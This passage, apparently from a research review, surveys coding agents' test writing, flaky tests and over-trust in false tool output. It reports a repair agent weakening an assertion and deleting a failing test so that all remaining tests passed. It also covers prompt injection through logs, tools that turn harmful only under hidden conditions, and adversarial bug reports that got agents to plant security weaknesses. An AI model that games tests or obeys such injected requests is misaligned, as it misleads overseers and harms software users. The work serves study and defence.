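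A test counted as valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix. By this measure, 30.5% of the tests by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were valid, 34.6% of those by DeepSeek-R1 and 48.4% of those by GPT-5. Even when a model's patch passed all the developers' tests, between 46% and 68% of the tests the model had written with it were invalid. Many of these had simple defects, such as not compiling or leaving out the condition that triggers the bug. The models could not run anything, and an agent that can run its tests would notice some of those defects. It would not notice a misreading shared by its patch and its tests, because the tests would pass.

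### Tests written from faulty code

An agent that writes the code first can also read a mistake in that code and repeat it in the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how much faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. The researchers had 11 models write tests for 318 methods (small pieces of a program) from Defects4J, once from the faulty version of each method and once from the fixed version. Then they ran every test on both versions. A test that passes only on the faulty version confirms the bug as correct behavior, and a test that fails only on the faulty version exposes it.

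One of the methods compares two pieces of text. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and "abc" should equal "abc" whichever kind holds it. The faulty method treated identical text as unequal when the two objects were of different kinds. A model that was shown this code wrote a test that expected the same wrong result.

The researchers also had each model read the faulty code and write a short description of what the method should do, then used that description in place of the code. The table gives results as shares of all the tests each model wrote, averaged across the models.

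| What the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |

The percentages are small because most tests check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect, so the effect is easier to see by counting methods. Given faulty code, the average model wrote at least one test that confirmed the bug for 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one that exposed it for 45. It exposed the bug in more methods, 55, when it saw neither the code nor the description and had only the method's name, inputs and surroundings to go on.

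The description raised the number of methods with exposed bugs to 73, but only when it replaced the code. Adding it to the code made almost no difference. Better models may not solve the problem either. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of bug-confirming tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72), presumably because a model that follows code closely also follows its mistakes.

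These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their only specification was the one they wrote themselves. A coding agent normally also has the user's request, which may reduce this effect. The results are still a reason to write tests from the request before looking at the code.

### What agents' tests check in real projects

A test can confirm or expose a bug only if it checks something. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked at what agents' tests check in real projects. They collected 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from 2,807 GitHub projects, all written by five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests contained 86,156 test patches, each made up of all the changes one pull request makes to one test file.

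A program searched the added lines of each patch for assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expectation. It classed a patch as weak if it contained no assertion, or if its assertions did no more than one of the following:

- check that a result exists
- check that something is true, without comparing a value
- check that the code called a stand-in component
- compare the output with a saved copy of earlier output

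A patch counted as strong if it compared a value with an expected one or checked for a particular error, type or content. For the shipping function, a test that only calls `shipping_fee(20)` has no assertion. The assertion `assert shipping_fee(20) is not None` is weak because any fee satisfies it, while `assert shipping_fee(20) == 5` is strong.

By this measure, 80.2% of the patches had weak oracles or none. That figure makes the tests look worse than they are, because a patch that edits a few lines of a file that already has good assertions may contain none itself and count as weak. Among newly created files, which avoid this problem, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so it heavily influences the overall figure. Even a test without an assertion has some use, since it still fails if the code crashes.

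A strong oracle can still be wrong. The test in the voucher example that checks for 45 euros would count as strong because it compares an exact value. The classification shows whether a test could catch a wrong result, but not whether the expected result is right.

Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with the strongest tests, which combined several kinds of check, had 28% higher odds of being merged after adjusting for size, project popularity, agent, programming language and type of task. For a pull request with a 70% chance of being merged, that would mean about 75%. Before adjustment, the merge rate was lower for pull requests with the strongest tests (59.7%) than for those with only weak ones (72.6%), but the former added 4.2 times as much code and went to more popular projects, where reviewers commented more. The higher adjusted odds may be because maintainers value the tests,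 or because developers who ask agents for good tests also ask for better code.

### Agents' tests and people's tests

People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from agents' and people's pull requests. It rated 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of people's. This is compatible with the 80.2% figure for weak patches, because this comparison leaves out files without assertions.

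The comparison has a serious flaw because the program that analysed the files could not properly read the plain `assert` statements that many Python programmers use, although it recognised assertions written as named functions, such as `assertEqual`. It found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of an equally large sample of agent files. Jhanglani and colleagues write that this invalidates a direct comparison of strength.

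Agents did better on edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs often fail. The researchers searched for five kinds, including zero, missing values and empty lists. Agents' files contained an average of 0.62 kinds, compared with 0.32 in people's files. The search could only find values written directly into a call, so it missed test inputs that a person kept in a separate list. It also found no negative numbers in either group, probably because Python reads −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the constant −1 finds nothing.

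Tests written by agents had 0.41 patterns per file that could make them flaky, compared with 0.30 in tests written by people. Agents more often used random numbers and read or wrote files, while people slightly more often used fixed waiting times. These figures count risky patterns, not tests whose results changed between runs. The researchers planned to run a sample of tests 100 times each but report no results from such runs.

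### How many faults a suite catches

Mutation testing, which counts how many planted faults the tests catch, is a more direct way to judge tests than counting assertions and edge cases. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this for 165 command-line programs in *TestSuiteBench*. They gave an agent a detailed specification of each program, without the code, and asked for a complete test suite. They then ran the suite on the correct program and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement.

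The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, wrote test suites that caught 55.5% of the planted faults. Suites written with GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and those written with the other four models caught less than 40%. So even with the best agent's tests, p (the chance that wrong code passes) is about 45% for these faults.

Misunderstanding the specification explains little of this. About 96% of Opus's tests passed on the correct program, and when Opus wrote the programs itself from the same specifications, its code passed 91.8% of the reference tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol could consult a working copy of each program while writing its tests, the share of its tests that passed on the correct program rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults they caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

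The agents missed faults mostly because they tested too few combinations of inputs. One program, ast-grep, searches code for patterns and must accept several files at once. A planted fault made it ignore the second file. Opus wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested only one file and missed it. Another planted fault made ast-grep produce a script for the wrong command shell. Opus tested that feature with the right input, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

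Different models missed many of the same faults. Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of the faults, while Opus alone caught 54% when counted the same way.

These planted faults are unusually hard to catch. Most made only one reference test fail, in suites with a median of 679 tests, and an agent's real mistakes may be more obvious. But the specifications were unusually good, with a median length of about 5,600 words. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the projects' own documentation, Sol's score dropped from 25.5% to 4.0%. A two-sentence request gives an agent even less information than that documentation.

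The tests also produce false fails. Opus's suites contained roughly 860 tests on average. If 96% of the tests in such a suite are valid, the other 4% reject the correct program, so an agent that wrote a perfect program would see about 30 failures. For each one, it would have to decide whether to change the code or the test.

### When agents repair failing tests

It is often easier for an agent to make a failure disappear by changing the test than by fixing the code. The correct test `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0` fails on the original shipping function. An agent can fix the function by changing `>` to `>=`, or it can change the test to `assert shipping_fee(50) >= 0`. Both edits make the test pass, but the changed test accepts the wrong fee of 5 euros.

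*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) documents such edits in a system that tested the screens of a large business application. One agent wrote the tests, and another rewrote those that failed and ran them again. In one case, a test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth attempt, the repair agent replaced this with a check that almost any non-zero value would pass. In another case, the agent repeatedly failed to repair a test and then deleted it. The final report showed that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

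The system had no record of what each test was for, and its only feedback was whether the test passed. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion and any deletion of a test. The study covers 300 reports from a single system and shows that agents weaken or delete tests, but it doesn't show how often. Forbidding all changes to tests would also be a mistake, because some tests are wrong. The agent has to check the specification to find out which ones, because a test result alone doesn't show whether the test is wrong.

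Tests that use mock objects can weaken less visibly. A mock object is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a bank's payment service. The test sets the mock's replies in advance and can check afterwards how the code used it. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a function that charges a card and may try up to three times if the bank doesn't answer. In the test, the mock bank doesn't answer the first call but approves the second. Correct code then stops, but a faulty version calls the bank a third time. Both versions report that the payment succeeded, so both pass a check on the result. Only a check that the code called the bank exactly twice exposes the fault.

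Ning and colleagues removed the mock objects, replies and checks from 165 Java and Python test suites and asked models and agents to write replacements. Three agents, all built on DeepSeek-v4-pro, could run the tests and revise their work, while the model on its own had one attempt. In Java, 44% of the tests passed for the model alone, compared with between 71% and 89% for the agents.

The checks themselves did not improve, and in Python the agents reproduced only 37% to 47% of the reference suites' checks on mocks, compared with 72% for the model alone. Some agents ran out of time, but that explains only a small part of the difference, because the agents created nearly as many of the right mock objects as the model alone did. Some of their checks may also have been valid alternatives to the reference ones. The agents were filling in missing parts of tests rather than repairing broken tests,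 but they have the same incentive in both tasks. A missing check never makes a test fail, so an agent that revises until its tests pass gets no signal that a check is missing.

### Whether writing tests helps the agent

An agent's own tests might still improve its code if working out the expected results forces it to think about the task. The evidence for this is limited. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, models that saw only the faulty code wrote patches that passed the developers' tests for 21–26% of bugs. When they also saw the tests that exposed the bug and had to write more such tests, their patches passed for 35–47%.

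Writing tests can hardly have caused that rise, since the models wrote the patch before the tests. In another version of the experiment, the models saw the same developer-written tests but predicted which lines of code would run instead of writing tests. They produced passing patches for between 37% and 56% of the bugs. The models probably benefited from seeing the developers' tests and from tracing what the program does.

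This agrees with the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which Claude Code and Codex fixed almost as many bugs without permission to run tests as with it. Neither experiment settles the matter, because neither compares agents that write tests before the code with agents that write none. Tests that didn't help with the original task can still be worth keeping, because they may catch a mistake in a later edit. How often they do depends on whether they include the inputs and oracles that agents tend to leave out.

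## What if the same code passes one run and fails the next?

A flaky test can mislead an agent even if its input is well chosen and its expected value is right, because its result depends on something besides the code.

### Why results change

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) was the first extensive study of why tests pass one run and fail the next on the same code. The researchers examined 201 changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and could classify the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test didn't wait properly for something that takes time. For example, one test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer to start. The developers changed the test to wait up to three minutes for the server to respond.

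Concurrency accounted for 32 of the fixes. Parts of a program that run at the same time can reach shared data in an unpredictable order. If two customers buy the online shop's last lamp at the same moment, the program may sell it to both, but only if it checks the stock for both purchases before recording either one.

In another 19, the result depended on the order of the tests. Suppose the shop keeps its free-shipping threshold in a shared setting, and a test of a sale lowers it to 10 euros and doesn't restore it. `test_small_order`, which expects a fee of 5 euros on a 20-euro order, fails if it runs next but passes if it runs alone. An agent that runs one test file and a server that runs the whole suite can then get opposite results, and repeating either run won't change its result.

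Most of the other fixes dealt with random numbers, the computer's clock, network connections, and memory or files that a program didn't release. Agents' own tests may be especially prone to problems with random numbers, since Jhanglani and colleagues found that they use random numbers more than people's tests do.

The mix of causes varies with the language and the software. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites a study of Python projects in which test order caused 59% of the flakiness. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) analyses 559 reports of flaky tests that had been fixed in SAP HANA, a large commercial database. Concurrency caused 23% of the cases and time limits 16%. About 10% came from brittle oracles, such as a test that expected results in a fixed order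 when the database could return them in any order. In 6%, the fault was in the database itself.

Google has published some of the few company-wide rates of test flakiness. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. This last figure is the most relevant to coding agents because they often see a test fail just after they edit the code. But it doesn't mean that 84% of new failures were false alarms, because a flaky test can also fail when the code is broken.

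### What rerunning the tests does

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes a common rule of rerunning the test three times and counting it as passed if any rerun passes.

Suppose a suite has 500 tests, and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. Correct code passes all of them with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so it fails the suite about 39% of the time. If a team runs the whole suite up to three times and accepts any pass, it rejects correct code only when all three runs fail, which has a probability of 0.39³, or about 6%.

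Suppose the code has a real fault, such as the double sale of the lamp, that makes one of the 500 tests fail in 20% of runs. That test fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the team accepts any pass in three runs of the test, it therefore misses the fault about 99% of the time. If the team reruns the whole suite instead, chance failures in the other tests sometimes block the faulty code too, and the code gets through about 86% of the time.

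| Rule | Correct code fails | Faulty code passes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the suite once | 39% | 49% |
| Run the suite up to three times, accept any pass | 6% | 86% |
| Run each failed test up to twice more, accept any pass | Almost never | 99% |
| Run the suite three times, require three passes | 78% | 11% |

No rule in the table does well on both kinds of error, because each one reduces several runs to a single pass or fail. Counting the failures works better. Suppose a test fails and the agent runs it ten more times. A test that fails by chance once in 1,000 runs will fail again in about 1% of cases, while the test that exposes the double sale will fail again in about 89%.

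The arithmetic assumes that tests fail independently, which they often don't. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 10,000 test runs for each of 24 Java projects, which had 810 flaky tests in total. Three quarters of these tests belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, and the groups averaged 13.5 tests each. The main causes were network problems and unstable external software or services. If the 500 tests formed 37 such groups, and each group failed together once in 1,000 runs, correct code would fail the suite less than 4% of the time. But reruns would help less, because an outage that lasts an hour can affect all three runs.

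### Flaky tests that find real faults

Intermittent failures often come from a real bug in the program. In 24% of the fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, developers changed the program, sometimes along with the test, and 94% of those program changes fixed a bug there.

A flaky test can also fail consistently because someone has just broken the code. Haben, Habchi and colleagues studied this in 10,000 consecutive builds of the web browser Chromium (*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, 2023). Chromium's test system reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build continue if any rerun passes. The researchers counted a failure as a real fault if every rerun also failed. More than a third of these faults were caught by tests that were flaky at other times.

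A test's past flakiness is a poor reason to dismiss its new failures. Haben and colleagues evaluated programs that predict from a test's wording whether it is flaky. When these programs labeled a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time, yet relying on them would have meant dismissing 76.2% of the failures that revealed real faults. Both figures can be true because flaky failures far outnumbered real ones. The 76.2% may be too low, since the study counted a real but intermittent fault as flakiness if any rerun passed.

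### Rerunning stored patches

Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *AgentAssay* that a coding agent can also behave differently on each attempt, even with the same model, instructions and tools. If an agent passes the tests in seven of ten attempts, the other three patches may be wrong, or all ten may be right and the tests flaky. Running the tests repeatedly on each saved patch helps to separate these explanations, while rerunning the agent mixes variation in its patches with variation in the tests.

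Ding, Tong and colleagues (October 2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, kept the patches fixed and reran only the tests. Some of the patches came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and compares the versions by their results on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers reran 1,929 of its 6,006 recorded evaluations. Each evaluation tested one version's patch for one task. They tested each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, to check whether a slow computer changed the results.

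Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed results across the three normal runs, and both came from the same task. In another 23, all six runs gave the same result, but it differed from the original record. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the reruns could not reach because they had no internet access. Seven followed a change to the benchmark's list of required tests.

There was no known cause for the remaining seven, all patches for one Django task. They passed all 42 runs on the first computer. When one of the researchers repeated the experiment on a second computer, the patches failed all 42, with database errors like those in the original record. Repeating a test on one machine can't reveal a cause that stays constant on that machine.

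Changes to dependencies, the outside software that a project or its tests rely on, may have had a similar effect. When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt copies of the test environments, the majority result changed for 16 of the 1,929 evaluations. Eight of the 16 involved patches for the astronomy library Astropy that had failed every run in the old environment and passed every run in the new one. The two environments had different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but Ding and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the change.

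None of these disagreements changed the two decisions that Ding and colleagues could reconstruct. The best version of the agent, which had solved 100 of 200 tasks, stayed ahead of the runner-up, which had solved 87. The full system also still ranked above a variant without self-improvement and another without open-ended exploration.

These decisions were easy to preserve because at least 13 results would have had to change to displace the best version. The study provides little evidence about cases where versions had similar scores. It also couldn't test the choices the system made during its search, when a wrong result might have led the system to build on a different version.

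### When dependencies are unavailable

Graders sometimes block internet access so that agents can't download the published fix and outside servers can't affect the results. This can make correct patches fail, because some projects written in Go download libraries during testing. Ding and colleagues replayed patches that SWE-Bench Pro had accepted, with the original benchmark's network-blocking option turned on. The option changed the test conditions for 59 of the patches, and all 59 still passed. With a sample that small, the true rejection rate could be almost 5%, so the study couldn't rule out the 3% rate it was designed to detect.

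Some accepted patches did fail in a stricter setup that supplied only the libraries the reference solution needed. Ding and colleagues tried it on 11 tasks chosen because the reference solution changed the project's libraries. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 accepted patches failed every run. All six passed once their own libraries were available. In one task, patches from three different models had each added a version of a library that the reference solution didn't use.

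The tasks were selected to make this problem likely, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common it is. The six failures do show a weakness in how benchmark makers check their tests. Deng and colleagues, for example, screened SWE-Bench Pro for flaky tests by running the reference solution several times, which would have missed all six of these failures.

An extension to 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive. Two accepted patches crashed in one of their offline runs, but the reference solution for one task also crashed the same way in one of its three normal runs, so the researchers couldn't tell whether blocking the network had contributed. In the main experiment, 9 of 112 patches that the benchmark had recorded as failures passed every rerun, and the researchers did not determine why.

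### What an unstable result does to an agent

An agent that mistakes a chance failure for a real one will look for a fault that isn't there and may change correct code. In the 500-test suite, correct code passes 61% of the time, so a harmless but useless edit will often appear to have fixed the problem.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real failure as flaky. Micco wrote that it was quite common for people at Google to ignore real failures in flaky tests.

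No one appears to have published an experiment that gives coding agents tests known to be flaky and measures how often they make each mistake. In the closest study, by Wang and colleagues, agents usually dismissed a final test failure as unrelated to their edits or older than them, and rarely checked. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of those that ended on a pass. But the failing tests were the agents' own, and the study did not establish whether any were flaky.

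Most of those agents did not run the failing test on the starting code, but a single run is not enough if the test is flaky. If an older fault shows up in 20% of runs, the starting code will pass a single run four times out of five, and the agent will wrongly blame its own edit. The agent needs to run the test several times on both the starting code and the edited code.

Agents rerun tests, but not necessarily to check whether the result changes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, changing how it filtered the output each time, and still didn't find the cause of two errors. Reading the code and the log may not reveal the cause either. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), researchers using both could identify a cause for only 36 of 86 flaky tests of whole applications.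 Some failures came from conditions that the test's code doesn't show, such as a slow price feed or an unavailable website.

### What it does to a training reward

In training, a false fail gives a correct attempt the reward of a wrong one. If these errors are random, they add noise but don't favour one correct solution over another. Errors caused by the missing libraries are more harmful. As Ding and colleagues note, they affect patches whose dependencies differ from those of the reference, so a model trained with that grader could learn to avoid suitable libraries.

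Rerunning failed tests until one run passes would keep most chance failures from affecting the reward, but it would also reward code with intermittent faults. Under the three-run rule, code that sells the last lamp twice in 20% of runs would pass about 99% of the time, so the model would have almost no incentive to fix it.

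## Do agents notice when the feedback from running code is false?

A flaky test's result is still accurate for the run that produced it. But a broken test runner, a log from the wrong version of the code, or an attacker can make the feedback itself false. The agent can notice the error only if the feedback conflicts with something else it knows or checks.

### Altered numbers from a code executor

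In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice false output from a code executor, a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns what it prints. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The programs ran normally, but the researchers secretly changed every number in the output before the model read it.

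They multiplied or divided each number by a factor of 1 + p/100, where p is the size of the error in percent. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for small changes (p from 1 to 100) and between about 2 and 101 for large ones. On half the problems, they also reversed the sign. If the right answer was 200 and p was 10, the model would read 220, 181.818, −220 or −181.818.

The models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5% of cases on average when the changes were small, and in 24.5% when they were large. Trusting the tool is sensible when a model can't do the calculation itself, so Yang and colleagues also had each model try every problem three times without the tool. On the problems a model got right at least twice, it still gave the false number 33.5% of the time.

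The rate for small changes ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because both models solved more than nine in ten problems unaided. Models adopted plausible errors more often. When the false number kept the right sign, they adopted it about half the time, even on problems they could solve. The 14 models did not include the strongest ones available. Yang and colleagues tested four of those, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but only on web search, where the models adopted about half of the false results.

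### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Many models seem to have suspected that something was wrong. Nearly all called the code executor more often when its output was false. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models gave the false number, they had mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and written down the correct value 64–73% of the time. The GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4–14% of such runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

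Agents that doubted a result rarely told the user so in their final message. Across web search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result came with a warning.

Six models also adopted a false number 40.2% of the time on average when it came from the code executor, but 1.8% of the time when the same number came in the user's message. For web search, the source made almost no difference (75.4% and 77.4%). The models' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, and a model without a tool result may work out the answer itself. Even so, resistance to a user's false claim is poor evidence that an agent will resist a false log.

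### When false feedback is worse than none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a false result only cancels the benefit of having a tool or leaves the agent worse off than if it had no tool. The experiment kept the agent's instructions, permitted actions and step limit the same and changed only the text that the tool returned, which was accurate, was misleading or contained no evidence.

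The main task was to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with persistently misleading ones. GPT-4o, a stronger but now old model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. It did much better than Qwen2.5-7B without search results, but its greater ability did not protect it from misleading ones.

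A smaller trial used a calculator, which is closer to running code. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of 100 school maths problems with a working calculator, 52% in the fallback condition and 14% with a calculator whose answers were wrong, typically by about 10%. The faulty calculator always gave the same wrong answer to the same expression, so repeating a calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

The damage was much smaller when only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. A coding agent that reads one outdated log may likewise recover after its next test run, while an agent with a broken test runner gets more false evidence every time it checks.

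### What reduces over-trust

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. They told models to compare tool results with their existing knowledge, verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or report conflicts to the user. For web search, they also added labels rating each result's reliability, and they trained some models further. The table shows how often models adopted false results before and after these remedies. The first four rows are averages over six models, and the last is for the model that improved most.

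| Remedy | Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify conflicts | Code executor | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| Instruction to compare with own knowledge | Code executor | 40.2% | 31.2% |
| Instruction to report conflicts | Code executor | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Label saying "Low" reliability | Web search | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| Training to prefer answers that resist false results | Web search | 83.1% | 78.4% |

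The instruction to verify worked best overall, since it also left accuracy almost unchanged when tools returned correct results. Models still adopted nearly a third of the false outputs. Other kinds of training did worse. When the researchers added worked examples of resisting false results, two of three models adopted more false results than before. Rewarding correct answers also made two of the three worse.

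Models can also be trained to state their confidence more accurately. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models both for correct answers and for stating a confidence that matched their accuracy. This cut the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% on search tasks. But the researchers didn't falsify the tools' results, so the experiment doesn't show whether better confidence estimates protect an agent from false results.

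Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, had more success by requiring a check. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 maths problems and falsified at most one tool result per problem. Both models solved every graded problem when all the tool results were correct. With one false result, accuracy fell to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the program running the agent prompted it to review its work before submitting a final answer, both models returned to 100%.

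When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The models could call a separate reviewer or use a second method of checking, but when a result was false, they called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and used the second method in 19 of 55. In one successful check, a tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3. Sonnet worked out that the value should be 16, ran the same calculation again and got 16.

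That recovery was easier than it would be in many real cases. The false result appeared only once, so repeating the call returned the true value, and the problems were simple enough to solve without a tool. The compulsory review also made each model wrongly question one of 31 true results, although this didn't change any final answers. The experiment is still a reason to build checks into the program that runs a coding agent, because agents often don't use optional ones.

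A check can also reject false evidence without leading to a right answer. Zhang and colleagues repeated searches and discarded inconsistent results. For Qwen2.5-7B, this removed nearly all the misleading evidence, but the score improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the check made performance worse. A coding agent that distrusts its test log has the same problem. It needs either another way to run the code or to understand the code well enough to judge it by reading.

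### False test reports

These studies altered computed values or search results, not test verdicts, so their rates don't measure how often a coding agent would accept a false "passed" or "failed". An agent can check one sum in its reasoning, but it can rarely work out the results of 500 tests that way. It can, however, read the code and compare it with a suspicious error message.

The closest experiment, in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026), used 27 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect saved program. The researchers gave a model the correct program with a real failure report from the incorrect one, presented as a report on the current code. The model could leave the program unchanged. With five attempts per task, it had 135 chances to break a correct program.

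| What the model read | Programs broken by 7B model | Programs broken by 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the current code | 5 | 4 |
| Notice that no report was available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 2 | 17 |
| Old failure report | 12 | 34 |

The two models are small versions of Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task was to decode text by shifting its letters, and the wrong program shifted them by 12 places instead of 4. After reading the old report, the 7B model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The 14B model didn't repeat that mistake, but it broke more programs overall.

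For the 14B model, the difference between old and current reports is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the harm came from asking a model to revise working code at all, since it broke 17 programs when given neutral text. After Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between the old report and the neutral text could be due to chance. They also ran repairs with the pass or fail verdict reversed, but they don't report those results separately.

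One proposal is to attach a digital fingerprint of the code and the test suite to every test report. The program that runs the agent then ignores any report whose fingerprint doesn't match the current code. In the recorded attempts, this rule would have blocked all 12 and all 34 failures caused by old reports. It can't detect a false report about the current version of the code.

A stricter policy also kept the last good version and accepted a change only if it passed a further set of tests. With this policy, the 7B model kept all 135 correct programs correct, up from 122 without it. But it repaired only 93 of 135 wrong programs, down from 100, because the policy blocked some useful changes.

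It is also unclear how much small models use test reports. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 26 cases when shown their failed code and the facts from the tests, a net 15 more than when shown the same code with generic filler. But they also solved 26 when they started again without any feedback. Models that make so little use of true reports may also be less affected by false ones, so results from small models are a poor guide to larger agents.

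A false pass is probably harder to notice than a false failure, because it gives the agent no reason to look again. In an experiment with no falsified results, Wang and colleagues found that when an agent's code had failed the hidden tests at one stage, the agent did not notice the error in 94.9% of the following stages. No published study appears to have given current coding agents false verdicts on whole projects and counted how often they noticed.

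### Three routes for an attacker

An attacker can mislead a coding agent through the bug report, the test files or the text that tools return. These routes need different defences.

An attacker can mislead an agent with a bug report even when every test result is true. The attacker describes a plausible problem and requests a change that makes the software less secure. The agent makes the change, and the tests check the same behaviour as before. Many open-source projects accept bug reports from anyone, so the attacker doesn't need access to the code.

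When an attacker or the agent itself alters a test file, the standard for judging code changes, so the test runner can accurately report that faulty code passes and correct code fails. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to look for contradictions between the tests and the task before the agent starts. One model writes a formal specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests' requirements into the same formal language. A proof checker can then show that any program that follows the specification must fail a particular test. The proof doesn't establish whether the test or the specification is wrong, because the first model may have misread the task.

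Hostile text in tool output works differently, since it can contain instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a log or error message might tell the language model to do something the user never requested. The test results in the same log can all be accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal the attack. The defence has to stop the agent from treating text in a log as a command.

A hostile tool may also return nothing suspicious. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,970 simulated cases in which a tool behaved normally during an agent's trial runs and did harm only when the final action met certain hidden conditions. The paper's defence checked that final action together with the tool's earlier behaviour. The best version let through 4.2% of harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones. A combined score for safety and usefulness fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100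 on unfamiliar kinds of cases. The cases didn't involve test runners specifically, but they show why a few normal trial runs don't prove that a tool can be trusted when the result matters.

### Malicious patches that pass the tests

The best evidence on how attacks fare against tests concerns misleading bug reports. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote 51 such reports for copies of five well-known Python projects and gave them to SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

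The researchers then ran each project's full test suite. For 35 of the 51 patches, no additional tests failed. Another 4 caused more failures but stayed within the number the project tolerates, and 12 failed outright. Of the 38 reports that aimed to weaken security, 24 led to patches with no new failures. The other 13 reports were meant only to waste time and computing power.

Results varied with the kind of attack. None of the ten patches aimed at the servers that build and test the software caused new test failures. Half of the 14 reports that asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix led to patches that failed the test suite. These patches may have been easier to catch because developers often add a test when they fix a security fault.

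In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 750 misleading reports. They wrote five versions of each of 150 genuine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, keeping the original problem but adding a request for code with a particular security weakness. They tried all 750 on agents built on three models. On average, 51.7% of attempts produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests and contained a working version of the weakness.

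That rate would probably be lower for ordinary malicious reports, because the researchers kept only reports that had already led another agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add the weakness and connect it to the program. Their results are more informative about the tests, since dividing the published rates shows how often patches passed with and without the weakness.

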